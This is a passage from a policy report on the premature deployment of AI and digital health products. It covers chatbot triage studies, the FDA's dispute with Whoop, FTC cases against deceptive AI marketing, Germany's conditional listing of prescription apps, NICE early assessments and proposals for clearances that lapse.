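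Evidence on how chatbots handle mental health crises is mixed. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested how each chatbot sorted psychiatric cases into four levels of urgency. The chatbots rated 23 emergencies as less urgent than they were, each time with a high confidence rating, so a user could not have spotted the errors by how sure the chatbots sounded. Mount Sinai found a worse problem in ChatGPT Health, whose suicide helpline alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they planned to harm themselves.

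Under the wellness policy, an app may offer to reduce stress but not to treat an anxiety disorder, even if its user has one. The Congressional Research Service reported that an FDA advisory committee's discussion of generative AI for mental health raised questions about how to separate wellness products from devices that need closer attention. A company that ran a clinical trial and advertised the result would move its app into the regulated category, while a rival that made only vague promises could stay out of it.

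### Whoop's blood pressure estimates

Whoop sells a fitness band by subscription. In May 2025 it was offering Blood Pressure Insights, which gave members a daily estimate of their blood pressure. The FDA did not describe the feature as AI in its letters, but the dispute over it shaped the current rules for AI wearables.

In July 2025 the FDA told Whoop that it was selling an unauthorised medical device. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025) argued that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, regardless of any disclaimers. It also described how a falsely low estimate could reassure someone with high blood pressure, who might then dismiss a correct high reading at the doctor's surgery as nerves and go untreated. The condition often has no symptoms that would alert the person to the mistake.

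Whoop refused to switch off its blood pressure feature after an FDA warning (Bloomberg Law, *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning*, 2025). Its chief executive, Will Ahmed, said that members "overwhelmingly support" the company's fight to keep it. Karow (2026), a consultant to device companies, interpreted this as an attempt to deflect attention from regulatory problems that Whoop had created itself, in the commentary *WHOOP, There It Is*. Ahmed made the claim after the FDA had objected, so it is weak evidence that members' requests led to the launch.

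Karow nevertheless thought the FDA's legal theory went too far. By the same logic, bathroom scales would be medical devices, because doctors use weight to diagnose obesity. Karow also saw little harm in people with high blood pressure getting a rough idea of it, since they would probably get a proper test if the number was worrying. That is a fair defence of estimates that are too high, but it does not address the FDA's concern about estimates that are too low.

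Whoop also had support in government. Weeks before the warning, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a congressional committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearables (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, *Blood Pressure Rising*, 2025). Whoop appealed to Kennedy directly. The FDA issued its new guidance in January 2026, and in June it said in its *Closeout Letter* (2026) that it would not enforce device rules against Whoop's modified version of the feature.

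The letter cited the new guidance and Whoop's changes to the product and its labelling, but no study of accuracy. Karow had found in January that Whoop's main visible change was to stop using terms such as "medical-grade" for the feature. The change in wording may make people rely on the estimates less, but it does not correct falsely low ones.

Two other companies took the slower route of obtaining clearance in the same year, Aktiia for a blood pressure monitor and Apple for a feature that notifies people of possible high blood pressure. All three companies sold to people who wanted to track their health, so demand alone cannot explain why Whoop launched without clearance. The companies differed in whether they accepted that the law required it. Now that the FDA has relaxed its policy, companies have less reason to seek clearance.

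### People who cannot see a doctor

In July 2026 a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment in 2025 for a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. He asked the court to stop ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe. Asked about the case, Alexander said that many people lack good or timely care and that chatbots can clarify the answers they already look for online.

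There is a good case for that view, since someone who cannot get an appointment may have only a chatbot to ask, as the venture capitalist Agarwala argued. A delay for testing would harm such people the most. A chatbot can also explain a test result or help someone prepare for a rare appointment, and a mistake in these tasks is less likely to be dangerous than one in an emergency. Nearly all users in Kikuchi and colleagues' survey found the information at least somewhat helpful, though they could seldom have checked whether it was correct.

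The opposing argument is that most people without a doctor can search the internet, so a chatbot should be compared with search rather than with no tool at all. In Bean and colleagues' study, the comparison group could search online and chose the right action about as often as participants with a chatbot. Bad advice can also do more harm to people without a doctor. An unnecessary trip to an emergency department may leave an uninsured patient with a large bill, and a patient with no doctor has nobody to correct false reassurance.

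Whether a chatbot helps people who have no doctor depends heavily on its accuracy. Suppose the 10,000 people with worrying symptoms in the earlier illustration have no doctor, and 50 of the 100 with an emergency would go to hospital without any advice. If everyone followed the chatbot, 99 would go at OpenAI's accuracy rate. At Mount Sinai's rate, about 48 would go, slightly fewer than without the chatbot.

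An untested chatbot is probably better than nothing for explaining medical information, but it may be worse than nothing for deciding whether to go to hospital. In Pew's survey, 20% of adults used chatbots to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. People with the least access to care have the most to gain from a good tool, but they are a minority of users. The benefit to them does not justify leaving the advice untested for everyone else. A trial that recruited uninsured people and compared a current chatbot with a search engine would show whether the chatbot helps the group that companies cite in its defence.

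## Legal action over AI marketing claims, 2024 to 2026

Whoop ended its dispute with the FDA partly by changing how it described its blood pressure feature. US advertising law also regulates how companies describe their products, including many AI products that the FDA never reviews, such as legal chatbots and writing detectors. A seller must have evidence for a factual claim before making it, a duty known as substantiation.

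### How a claim becomes deceptive

The FTC enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices. Suppose a company advertises an invented sepsis alarm that "catches 95% of cases". The FTC would examine the advertisement in three steps:

1. It establishes what the company claimed, directly or by implication.
2. It considers what a reasonable buyer would take the claim to mean. A hospital would probably expect the alarm to catch 95% of cases among patients like its own.
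3. It finds out what evidence the company held at the time. A test on children's records would not support the claim for a hospital that treats adults.

A company breaks the law if it advertises, without adequate evidence, that its alarm catches 95% of cases, even if a later trial shows that the claim is true. The FTC's complaint about a legal chatbot, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, alleged that the company's claims were false or misleading or "not substantiated at the time the representations were made".

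The level of validation the law requires depends on what a company claims. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes the standard as reliable evidence of sufficient quantity, quality and timeliness to support the claim. A company that promises fewer deaths would need something like an outcome trial, but no one could test a promise of "smarter care". A company can therefore legally sell a poorly tested product if its advertising promises little.

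### Operation AI Comply under two administrations

The FTC, then led by Lina Khan, launched Operation AI Comply in September 2024 with five cases. In three of them, it alleged that Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine used claims about AI to sell online shops that rarely earned the promised income. It said Ascend's customers lost at least $25 million. The fourth case was against DoNotPay, and all five commissioners supported these four cases.

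The commissioners split 3–2 on the fifth case. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce unlimited customer reviews from a few words of input, and the FTC alleged that this gave users the means to deceive shoppers. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the case, later became chairman under President Trump. In July 2025 the administration told the FTC, in its AI Action Plan, to review past orders and try to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The agency cancelled the Rytr order on 22 December 2025. According to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the FTC had apparently reopened and cancelled a final order on its own initiative only once or twice before in two decades.

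The Rytr case was about what customers might do with the software, but most of the others were about false promises, and the FTC kept bringing cases of that kind. In August 2025 it won judgments of more than $20 million over Click Profit, which had promised thousands of dollars a month from an "AI-powered" shop. Benesch's *One Year In, FTC's "Operation AI Comply" Continues Under New Administration* (2025) reported that a fifth of Click Profit's customers earned nothing after hosting fees and another third earned less than $2,500.

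By May 2026 the FTC had filed 13 AI-washing cases since 2024, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). But Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counted more than a dozen in 2025 alone. AI washing has no official definition that would settle the difference.

Seven of the last eight cases that DLA Piper counted involved claims made to other businesses. The thirteenth case was against Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms, which allegedly told small businesses that an AI tool called "Active Listening" picked up conversations through smart devices and used them to target advertisements, and that consumers had consented to this. The FTC alleged that the firms had no such tool, collected no voice data and instead resold email lists at a large markup. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised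 orders requiring the three firms to pay $930,000 in total.

The shift towards business customers matters for hospitals and schools because they also buy AI as organisations. A seller that misleads a hospital breaks the same rule as one that misleads a household. But many of the customers in these cases were small firms with no technical staff. Air AI, for example, told entrepreneurs that its software could replace customer-service staff and that they could earn tens of thousands of dollars within months or even days. The cases are weak evidence of whether a large hospital group is as easy to mislead.

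### A robot lawyer that no lawyer had checked

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer", at one time for $36 every two months. It advertised "ironclad" demand letters and said people could sue for assault without a lawyer. A customer could reasonably expect work close to a lawyer's.

The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service worked like a human lawyer. Staff had not checked the quality of most of the legal features' output, and the company had not employed or retained a lawyer to do it. An assault victim who chose the "Sue Now" feature could enter only a short phrase about the incident. The chatbot gave the same irrelevant reply to any further question, then produced a half-page letter demanding money. The website also credited the *Los Angeles Times* with praise that came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site for young contributors.

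Cost probably doesn't explain why DoNotPay skipped the tests, since a few lawyers could have marked a sample of letters within weeks. Excitement about ChatGPT cannot explain the original launch, because DoNotPay had sold subscriptions since 2019. In January 2022 it promised the State Bar of California that it would stop using the "robot lawyer" slogan, but it was still using the slogan after ChatGPT came out.

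In January 2025, the FTC approved the final order, which required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers. At $36 every two months, fewer than 900 subscriptions would bring in that amount in a year.

### A writing detector trained on research abstracts

Workado claimed that its detector could tell human writing from AI writing with 98.3% accuracy. It offered the tool mainly to marketers, students and other writers, with a paid version at $49 a month. The company said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

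According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway built the model behind Workado's AI-text detector for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado relied on the students' published results for academic writing and did not test the model on the kind of text its customers submitted. The students had also tested it on non-academic text, where its best accuracy was 74.5% and it recognised only 53.2% of AI-written text, so the figures that undermined Workado's claim were public.

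In a news release, the FTC called 53% the detector's "accuracy rate", which misdescribes how it failed. If the 74.5% and 53.2% came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector cleared about 96% of the human texts, while a coin toss would have cleared half. Its main failure was missing AI text. Even so, in the earlier example of 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, 38 of the 91 students it flagged (about 42%) would be innocent.

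In August 2025, the FTC voted 3–0 to approve a final order that banned Workado from making accuracy claims without adequate evidence but did not require it to pay anything. The proposed version also required the company to publish a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. Buyers who can read that evidence are better able to judge the product than the used-car buyers in Akerlof's model, who cannot tell good cars from bad before buying.

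### Weapon scanners in 800 schools

Evolv Technologies sold walk-through scanners that it said would detect weapons and ignore harmless items, so students would not have to empty their bags. It also claimed that the scanners cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. More than 800 schools in 40 states had them, and schools made up half of Evolv's business.

The FTC alleged that the scanners missed weapons while sounding alarms for laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 a student walked past a scanner with a seven-inch knife and used it to stab another student. School officials then raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means one false alarm for every two people who walk through, a school with 1,000 students would have about 500 bags to check each morning.

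Evolv had a test report to show districts that asked for outside evidence, and it described the testing as the work of a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped to design the experiment, worked with the testing centre to remove unfavourable findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences, as summarised in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024).

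The FTC alleged that Evolv made "a very deliberate choice" to market its scanners as AI, according to the complaint as quoted by Dori, a lawyer at Covington. The scanners detected only metal, and the FTC called the difference between them and metal detectors "solely a marketing distinction".

Schools wanted protection from guns and knives, and probably cared much less about the technology. The FTC's order let certain schools cancel Evolv contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, but Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reported that some were keeping the scanners. According to Government Technology, Baltimore's public schools had signed a four-year, $5.46 million deal while the FTC was still investigating.

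A Utah school district told KSL that its scanners were an effective deterrent and that fewer weapons had come onto campus since it installed them (*FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*). That may be true, because students who believe a scanner works may leave a knife at home. The Twente volunteers similarly believed that Proctorio would stop cheating. But a fall in weapons can have other causes, and the district had no comparison group. The district was paying $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for security staff, so staff made up about 78% of the four-year cost.

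In Rockford, Illinois, where five high schools spent more than $2.5 million on the scanners, NBC Chicago found records of five detected knives and repeated false alerts for laptops. Such records cannot show how many weapons the scanners missed. Before signing a contract, schools could have learned more in an afternoon, at little cost, by sending staff through with test knives and laptops, although a deceptive report made the need for a test less obvious.

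### An error rate that hospitals could not check

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarises hospital patients' condition and treatment, and at least four hospitals used it. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe" rate of less than one in 100,000, which are the same figure. A hallucination is an incorrect or misleading statement in the AI's output. The attorney general of Texas concluded that the figures "were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals". The state announced a settlement on 18 September 2024, a week before Operation AI Comply.

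Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figures. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company said that it had developed its own system for ranking errors by severity and that the industry had no common one. That is a reasonable point, but without a common system a hospital could not compare Pieces's rate of severe errors with a rival's, and the rate depended on which errors Pieces chose to call severe.

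A hospital would also have struggled to check the figure. To be 95% confident that the rate of severe errors was below one in 100,000, it would have had to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At two minutes each, reading them would have taken 10,000 hours. If the advertised rate was right, the 5.4 million summaries that Pieces said it had generated would contain up to about 54 severe errors. These estimates assume that the rate counts errors per summary.

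The agreement runs for five years and carries no financial penalty. It requires Pieces to define any accuracy measure it advertises, explain how it calculates the measure, and tell customers about known limitations and risks. The agreement did not establish the true error rate. Quarles' *Texas Attorney General Obtains Settlement of Alleged False and Misleading Statements* reports that Pieces had advertised review by board-certified clinicians, so the company did have some process for checking its output.

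Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that two health systems, Children's Health and OSF HealthCare, had also invested in Pieces, taking part in a $25 million funding round announced about a week earlier. A health system that owns part of a supplier gains when other hospitals buy the software, which gives it less reason to publicise bad results. But it may be able to examine the product more closely than an ordinary customer.

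### Advertisements for features that did not exist

The advertising industry also reviews its own members' claims through the National Advertising Division, part of the non-profit BBB National Programs. Its decisions have no legal force, but regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers can use them. According to Fleischaker, the division has repeatedly found companies advertising AI features that they had not yet released, showing demonstrations that the AI could not consistently match, and basing productivity claims on users' impressions instead of measurements.

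The last problem also affects hospitals that judge ambient scribes by asking doctors. Advertising an unreleased feature is a different fault from premature deployment, because customers may pay for a product to get the feature but can't be harmed by its errors before they can use it. A company that advertises early because of demand for AI may still take its time over the release.

### Three kinds of case

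The table sorts 14 cases, 13 from the FTC and one from Texas, by the evidence each seller had for its claim. The 13 cases DLA Piper counted may not be the same as the FTC cases in the table.

| What lay behind the claim | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| No real AI, or "AI" as a lure for a money-making scheme | Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, FBA Machine, Click Profit, Growth Cave, Cox Media | 6 |
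| Real AI that the seller had not tested for the claim | DoNotPay, Workado, IntelliVision, accessiBe, Air AI | 5 |
| Tested AI with an inflated result | Evolv, Pieces | 2 |
| None of these | Rytr | 1 |

Growth Cave settled in January 2026 over what Everything-PR described as a business opportunity and credit repair scheme. IntelliVision claimed that its face recognition software was free of racial and gender bias, which the FTC called false, misleading or unsubstantiated. accessiBe paid $1 million over claims that its AI could make a website meet accessibility guidelines.

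Some of these placements are debatable. A few of the online-shop sellers may have had working software, and accessiBe, Air AI or IntelliVision may have run tests and ignored the results. Counting the SEC's two cases against investment advisers would add two to the first row.

Like the SEC's cases, the six in the first row are weak evidence of premature deployment, because there was little or no AI to deploy. The cases involving untested AI are the most relevant. DoNotPay's customers relied on legal letters whose quality nobody had checked, and Workado's used a model outside the conditions its developers had designed it for. Evolv and Pieces are also relevant, because inflated test results can lead even a careful buyer to deploy AI prematurely. A school that believes a supplier's test was independent, for example, may decide not to run its own.

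Only Evolv and Pieces sold mainly to hospitals, schools or financial firms. Pieces denies the allegation. A few of the other products may have reached students or clinics, but their sellers did not depend on those customers.

### How much the cases can prove

Sellers who use "AI" as a lure must believe it attracts customers, and the money Ascend and Click Profit collected suggests they were often right. As with the SEC's cases, this is evidence that sellers responded to demand, but not that they would have tested for longer without it. The complaints record that tests were missing but seldom give the reason.

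The sellers with real products also advertised proof. Workado quoted a percentage, Evolv cited a supposedly independent report and Pieces quoted an error rate. These claims would have been pointless if customers had wanted any AI, tested or not, so customers seem to have wanted AI that worked. In the earlier illustration, such demand makes testing profitable only if buyers can tell a tested product from an untested one. If they can't, a company has little reason to pay for a test when it can make up the result.

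Regulators choose which cases to bring, so 14 cases cannot show how common the alleged conduct is. It is easier to prove that a company faked a capability than that a real system sometimes fails, which probably inflates the first row. Politics also affects which cases regulators bring. In 2026 the FTC proposed to warn companies that altering AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states could deceive consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Most of the cases settled, so no court tested the allegations in them.

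The reviews by DLA Piper, Skadden, Benesch and Fleischaker also don't measure whether enforcement changed what companies advertise. They contain case counts and advice to clients to keep records of their tests. A researcher could collect the accuracy claims on the websites of, say, 200 AI suppliers before and after a well-publicised order, and check how many began to cite a test. Without such a study, the best evidence is anecdotal and discouraging, since DoNotPay kept using a slogan after promising one regulator that it would stop.

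Small penalties may limit the effect of legal action. Air AI and its owners agreed to an $18 million judgment in 2026 but will pay only $50,000 because they could not afford the rest, CFO Dive reported. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling also stops the FTC from using one of its main court routes to recover money for past deception. If a company refuses to settle a case that rests only on the general ban on deception, the agency must win an administrative order and then file a second lawsuit to get money, according to DLA Piper.

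That ruling shaped the Evolv order. Ferguson argued that the court could stop Evolv from collecting future payments under contracts it had won by deception, but could not make the company return what schools had already paid. Another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, thought that even giving schools the right to cancel went too far.

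## Approvals that expire unless evidence arrives, 2019 to 2026

Advertising law can punish a seller for claims it cannot support, but usually only after customers have bought the product. Some health systems instead make evidence a condition of approval. A company may sell its product early if it promises to provide evidence, but it loses approval if the evidence does not arrive.

The compromise is worth having only if someone enforces the deadline, the study is good enough to reveal a product that does not work, and the authorities can withdraw the product once people want it. If the authorities cannot withdraw it, demand could keep a bad product in use even if demand had nothing to do with the launch.

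### Germany's apps on prescription

A 2019 law lets German doctors and psychotherapists prescribe health apps that public insurers pay for. The regulator, BfArM, has three months to check an app's data protection, technical quality and evidence. The maker has to show a medical benefit or an improvement in how care works for patients. The maker of a lower-risk app without this proof can ask for a provisional listing. Insurers then pay for the app while the maker runs a study, which is due after 12 months, or 24 at the latest. If the proof does not arrive, BfArM is supposed to remove the app from its directory.

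The maker sets its own price for the first year. A negotiated price applies from the 13th month, but negotiators cannot settle it until the trial period ends. Until then, insurers keep paying the maker's price, and they claim back the difference later. When BfArM removes an app, the price from the 13th month usually drops to zero, so the maker keeps its first-year income but owes the insurers everything it earned after that.

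The insurers' national association, GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), counted 74 apps that had entered the directory by the end of 2025.

| Status at the end of 2025 | Apps |
|---|---|
| Permanent from the start, with proof | 14 |
| Provisional at first, now permanent | 34 |
| Provisional and still on trial | 10 |
| Provisional at first, then removed | 16 |

Of the 50 apps that finished a trial period, 34 (68%) became permanent, about a fifth of them for a narrower use than the maker had first proposed. Seven of the 16 removals came in 2025, the most in any year. The insurers sort the apps by illness, so these totals do not show how many use AI. The German record is therefore evidence about conditional approval in general and only indirectly about AI. The pricing rules do treat AI separately, exempting apps whose main function relies on it from the caps on what other makers can charge before a price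 is negotiated.

BfArM rarely held makers to 12 months. Trial periods lasted 20 months on average. Of the 34 apps that became permanent, only four did so within a year, while 15 took exactly 24 months and two took longer. The regulator's review of the data took up part of that time, according to *Digital Health Applications (DiGAs) on a Fast Track*. The 24-month limit was firmer, but a lawsuit could extend it.

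The longest case involved sinCephalea, a migraine-prevention app that entered the directory in October 2022. BfArM removed it 24 months later because it saw no proof of benefit, but a court ordered the regulator to put the app back while the dispute continued. The maker became insolvent in February 2025, and the app left the directory for good in January 2026 after a higher court's decision. Insurers had paid €690 per prescription for more than three years, and they will probably not recover claims of over €10 million.

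GKV-Spitzenverband wants to abolish provisional listing and apply negotiated prices from the first day. It calculates that, for the 40 apps with a settled price, makers' prices averaged €552 and negotiated prices €227. It also calculates that insurers have paid €119 million more than they would have at negotiated prices, and have no right to reclaim €56 million of that. Some of the rest is at risk because nine makers had filed for insolvency by the end of 2025. In August 2026 a large group of insurers made similar demands in AOK-Bundesverband's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026), and also asked for a compulsory test period of at least 14 days and a contribution from patients.

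Insurers have an interest in lower prices because they pay the bills. The medical technology association BVMed called their conclusions one-sided and pointed to requirements that it considers partly opaque or very high. The high first-year price also helps small firms by giving them an income while they run a trial, but a maker keeps that income even if the trial fails. Insurers paid about €2.1 million in the first year for orthopy, an app for knee injuries that BfArM removed in 2025, and cannot reclaim any of it.

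### What the German studies could detect

Karl Broich, president of BfArM, wrote in a foreword to the app makers' own report that makers of permanently listed apps have consistently submitted randomised trials (Meskendahl and Bachmann 2026, in *DiGA-Report 2025*). The FDA asks for far less evidence for most AI devices. Broich also accepted that the trials vary considerably and that readers should check the reported effects for bias.

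*Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications (DiGAs)* (Zapp, Mielitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 publications about these studies. One publication covered 39 randomised trials that makers had run to get their apps approved. In 29 of the trials, participants knew whether they had the app, or the researchers did not report whether they knew. Most comparison groups were on a waiting list, and people who know they are waiting for treatment may rate their health lower. Since most trials relied on participants' own ratings, an app with no effect could look helpful.

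Some trials also lost up to 60% of their participants, which can make an ineffective app look effective. Suppose 30 of every 100 people get better with or without the app. If 60 of the 100 people using it drop out, none of whom had improved, and the researchers count only those who stayed, the app seems to help 30 of 40 people (75%), compared with 30 of 100 who get better in the comparison group. Careful researchers would account for the people who dropped out, but they would have to guess how those people fared.

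These weaknesses mostly favour the app, so a failed trial is stronger evidence that an app does not work than a permanent listing is that it does. But removal does not always mean a failed trial. McKinsey's *E-Health Monitor 2025* (2025) reported that four of the first ten removals came at the maker's own request, and that some apps had low use or money trouble.

Since February 2026, makers have also had to continuously collect data on how long and how often patients use an app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their health. The first data are due at BfArM in April 2027. Insurers and makers, who usually disagree, both expect this to produce paperwork and no insight. Their concern is reasonable because the data will include no comparison group.

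### Marketing, users and removal

Germans activated prescribed apps about 695,000 times in 2025, up 63% in a year, and a single obesity app, Oviva Direkt, accounted for 44% of the total. GKV-Spitzenverband attributes the growth largely to marketing. German law bans advertising prescription drugs to the public but allows it for these apps, and some makers have advertised "clinically confirmed" effects while their app was still on trial. Some makers work with telemedicine companies. The patient fills in a short questionnaire and has a video call with a doctor who has never treated them, and the doctor signs the certificate that the insurer needs. On this account, suppliers created much of the demand after the apps were listed.

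The removals provide little evidence on whether demand can protect an app, because few people used the removed apps. The 16 apps had about 19,000 prescriptions in total in their first years, judging by insurers' spending and the makers' prices, while Oviva Direkt had 307,000 activations in 2025 alone. Oviva Direkt is permanently listed, so BfArM has never had to decide whether to remove it.

The insurers' claim over sinCephalea implies more than 14,000 prescriptions after its first year, which makes it one of the more popular apps that BfArM tried to remove. The court order delayed its removal, and GKV-Spitzenverband mentions no campaign by patients in its account. Removal is also easier under this scheme than it would be elsewhere, because a prescription typically lasts 90 days and the insurers stop paying for new ones once an app leaves the directory.

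### England's conditional recommendations

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments are worth buying. In 2022 it began early value assessments for products that might meet "an unmet need or demand", according to *NICE’s early value assessment* (2025). Lovell, Barnish and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work for a university group that writes some of the assessments.

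An assessment takes about six months. Outside academics review the evidence and usually build a simple model of costs and benefits, and a NICE committee then recommends a product for use, for research only or not at all. If the committee allows use, it normally attaches a plan that lists the missing evidence. The company must say within six months how it will collect the data. It must also report on progress each year and submit the results, usually after three years, for a full assessment. Hospitals may buy the product in the meantime but are not required to.

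One of the AI topics, which NICE assessed in 2025, was software that helps urgent care staff spot fractures on X-rays. On the usual timetable, any product it allowed into use would be fully assessed in about 2028, so there is no result from that stage yet. The first assessments of any kind were due for review only in 2026, and no company had finished collecting its evidence when Lovell and colleagues wrote. NICE has continued to issue early-use guidance and had published 28 pieces by June 2026. In January it gave the makers of eight asthma apps three years to produce their evidence, according to McCarty (2026), in *NICE offers conditional endorsement for eight apps for asthma*.

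Nobody yet knows whether NICE will enforce its deadlines, but the design of the agreements gives some cause for doubt. NICE may withdraw its guidance if a company does not comply, but the agreements set no quality standard for the data, and the only clear penalty for poor data is a greater risk of rejection. Most plans rely on records from routine use instead of randomised trials. Lovell and colleagues fear a repeat of what happened with conditionally funded medicines, where companies often failed to deliver the data they had agreed to collect.

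Withdrawal would also cost money. A hospital that installs fracture software pays to train staff and connect the software to its imaging system, and it is unlikely to get that money back. Removing the software may cost more. A committee that meets in 2028 will therefore weigh the expense of removal, which makes it easier to keep a mediocre product than it would have been to refuse it in 2025. This can happen even if patients never asked for the product.

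### The FDA's TEMPO pilot

The FDA announced its own scheme, TEMPO, in December 2025 and linked it to ACCESS, a Medicare payment model for technology-supported care of chronic conditions such as diabetes, back pain and depression. If the FDA selects a device, the maker can supply it to patients in ACCESS without the usual authorisation. The FDA calls this "enforcement discretion", meaning the rules still exist but the agency chooses not to apply them. It can also set aside the rules for experimental devices. The rules on informed consent and ethics review can be set aside too, according to Mondaq's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program For Chronic Condition Devices*.

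In return, the maker collects data on how the device performs in everyday use and reports them to the FDA. The agency expects to admit up to about ten makers in each clinical area and to exclude devices that could cause serious harm. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* pointed out that the agency has not specified how much evidence a maker needs to be admitted.

The first participant, the glucose sensor maker Dexcom, joined on 22 July 2026, more than six months after applications opened. Its programme offers patients and clinicians "AI insights" and is meant to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. The FDA stated in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it had not yet evaluated whether devices in the pilot work for these uses. ACCESS started only in July, so by December the pilot had had about five months to produce data. The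 FDA was still accepting applications and had set no closing date.

Everyday data could reveal a sensor that fails or an app that patients abandon. They are less suited to showing that the programme lowers blood sugar, because people who join tend to be motivated, and those who join after a bad reading often improve anyway. Screening is even harder to evaluate this way, because the data will show a missed case only if the person has a laboratory test.

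On paper, the FDA could end its discretion at any time. Its dispute with Whoop over blood pressure estimates ended with the agency relaxing its policy, which suggests that ending discretion is harder once a product has users.

### Clearances that lapse

Lee and colleagues found that AI devices without reported validation had more recalls. They proposed that the FDA either require prospective studies or issue clearances that lapse if confirmatory data do not arrive. One of them, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, suggested a five-year limit in comments to MedTech Dive. A maker could keep its clearance by publishing clinical data or showing that the device works in practice.

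At present a cleared device stays on sale unless its maker withdraws it or the FDA builds a case against it, and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* identified few formal withdrawals. Under the proposal, a device would leave the market unless someone acted to keep it there. A five-year limit would come too late for the many faults that lead to a recall within a year. It would be most useful for software whose errors otherwise go unnoticed, such as a program that misses tumours, because someone would have to check for them.

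Cost is a serious objection for small firms. A trial that costs $1 million adds $1,000 per customer for a firm with 1,000 customers and $10 for one with 100,000. The German insolvencies show that small firms can fail even when insurers pay them generously, though they do not show that the trials were the cause. In October 2026 the trade association Pharma Deutschland cited a survey of app makers under economic pressure and called for reliable payment and less bureaucracy. The FDA could reduce the burden by asking for less evidence where the risk is low, which this report's definition of premature deployment would allow. The FDA would also have to carry out about 270 reviews a year if it reviewed each of the 1,357 devices on its December 2025 list every five years.

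If a clearance lapsed overnight, a hospital could also lose a tool that patients or staff depend on before it had a replacement. The hospitals that tested Epic's second sepsis model could not switch off the alerts even for a study. The FDA could instead stop new sales first and give existing users a fixed period to change over. That would protect patients, but it would also give the maker time to seek its customers' support, and hospitals that had paid to install the software would have reason to give it.

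Payment probably matters more than legal status here, because it kept computer-aided detection in use after large studies found no benefit. German insurers stop paying when an app leaves the directory, and BfArM has removed apps every few months. If an American clearance lapsed but Medicare and private insurers kept paying hospitals to use the software they already had, the lapse might change little.

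The evidence may also be poor. Once a product is on sale, people who can buy it have little reason to join a trial that might deny it to them, and its maker has an incentive to choose a comparison that is easy to beat. Germany still got randomised trials, but they compared products with waiting lists and lost many participants. A health service could get better evidence by letting hospitals start using a product in random order, as the University of Wisconsin did with its clinicians and ambient scribes. That works only if the regulator sets the trial design and decides what result would count as failure before the first sale.
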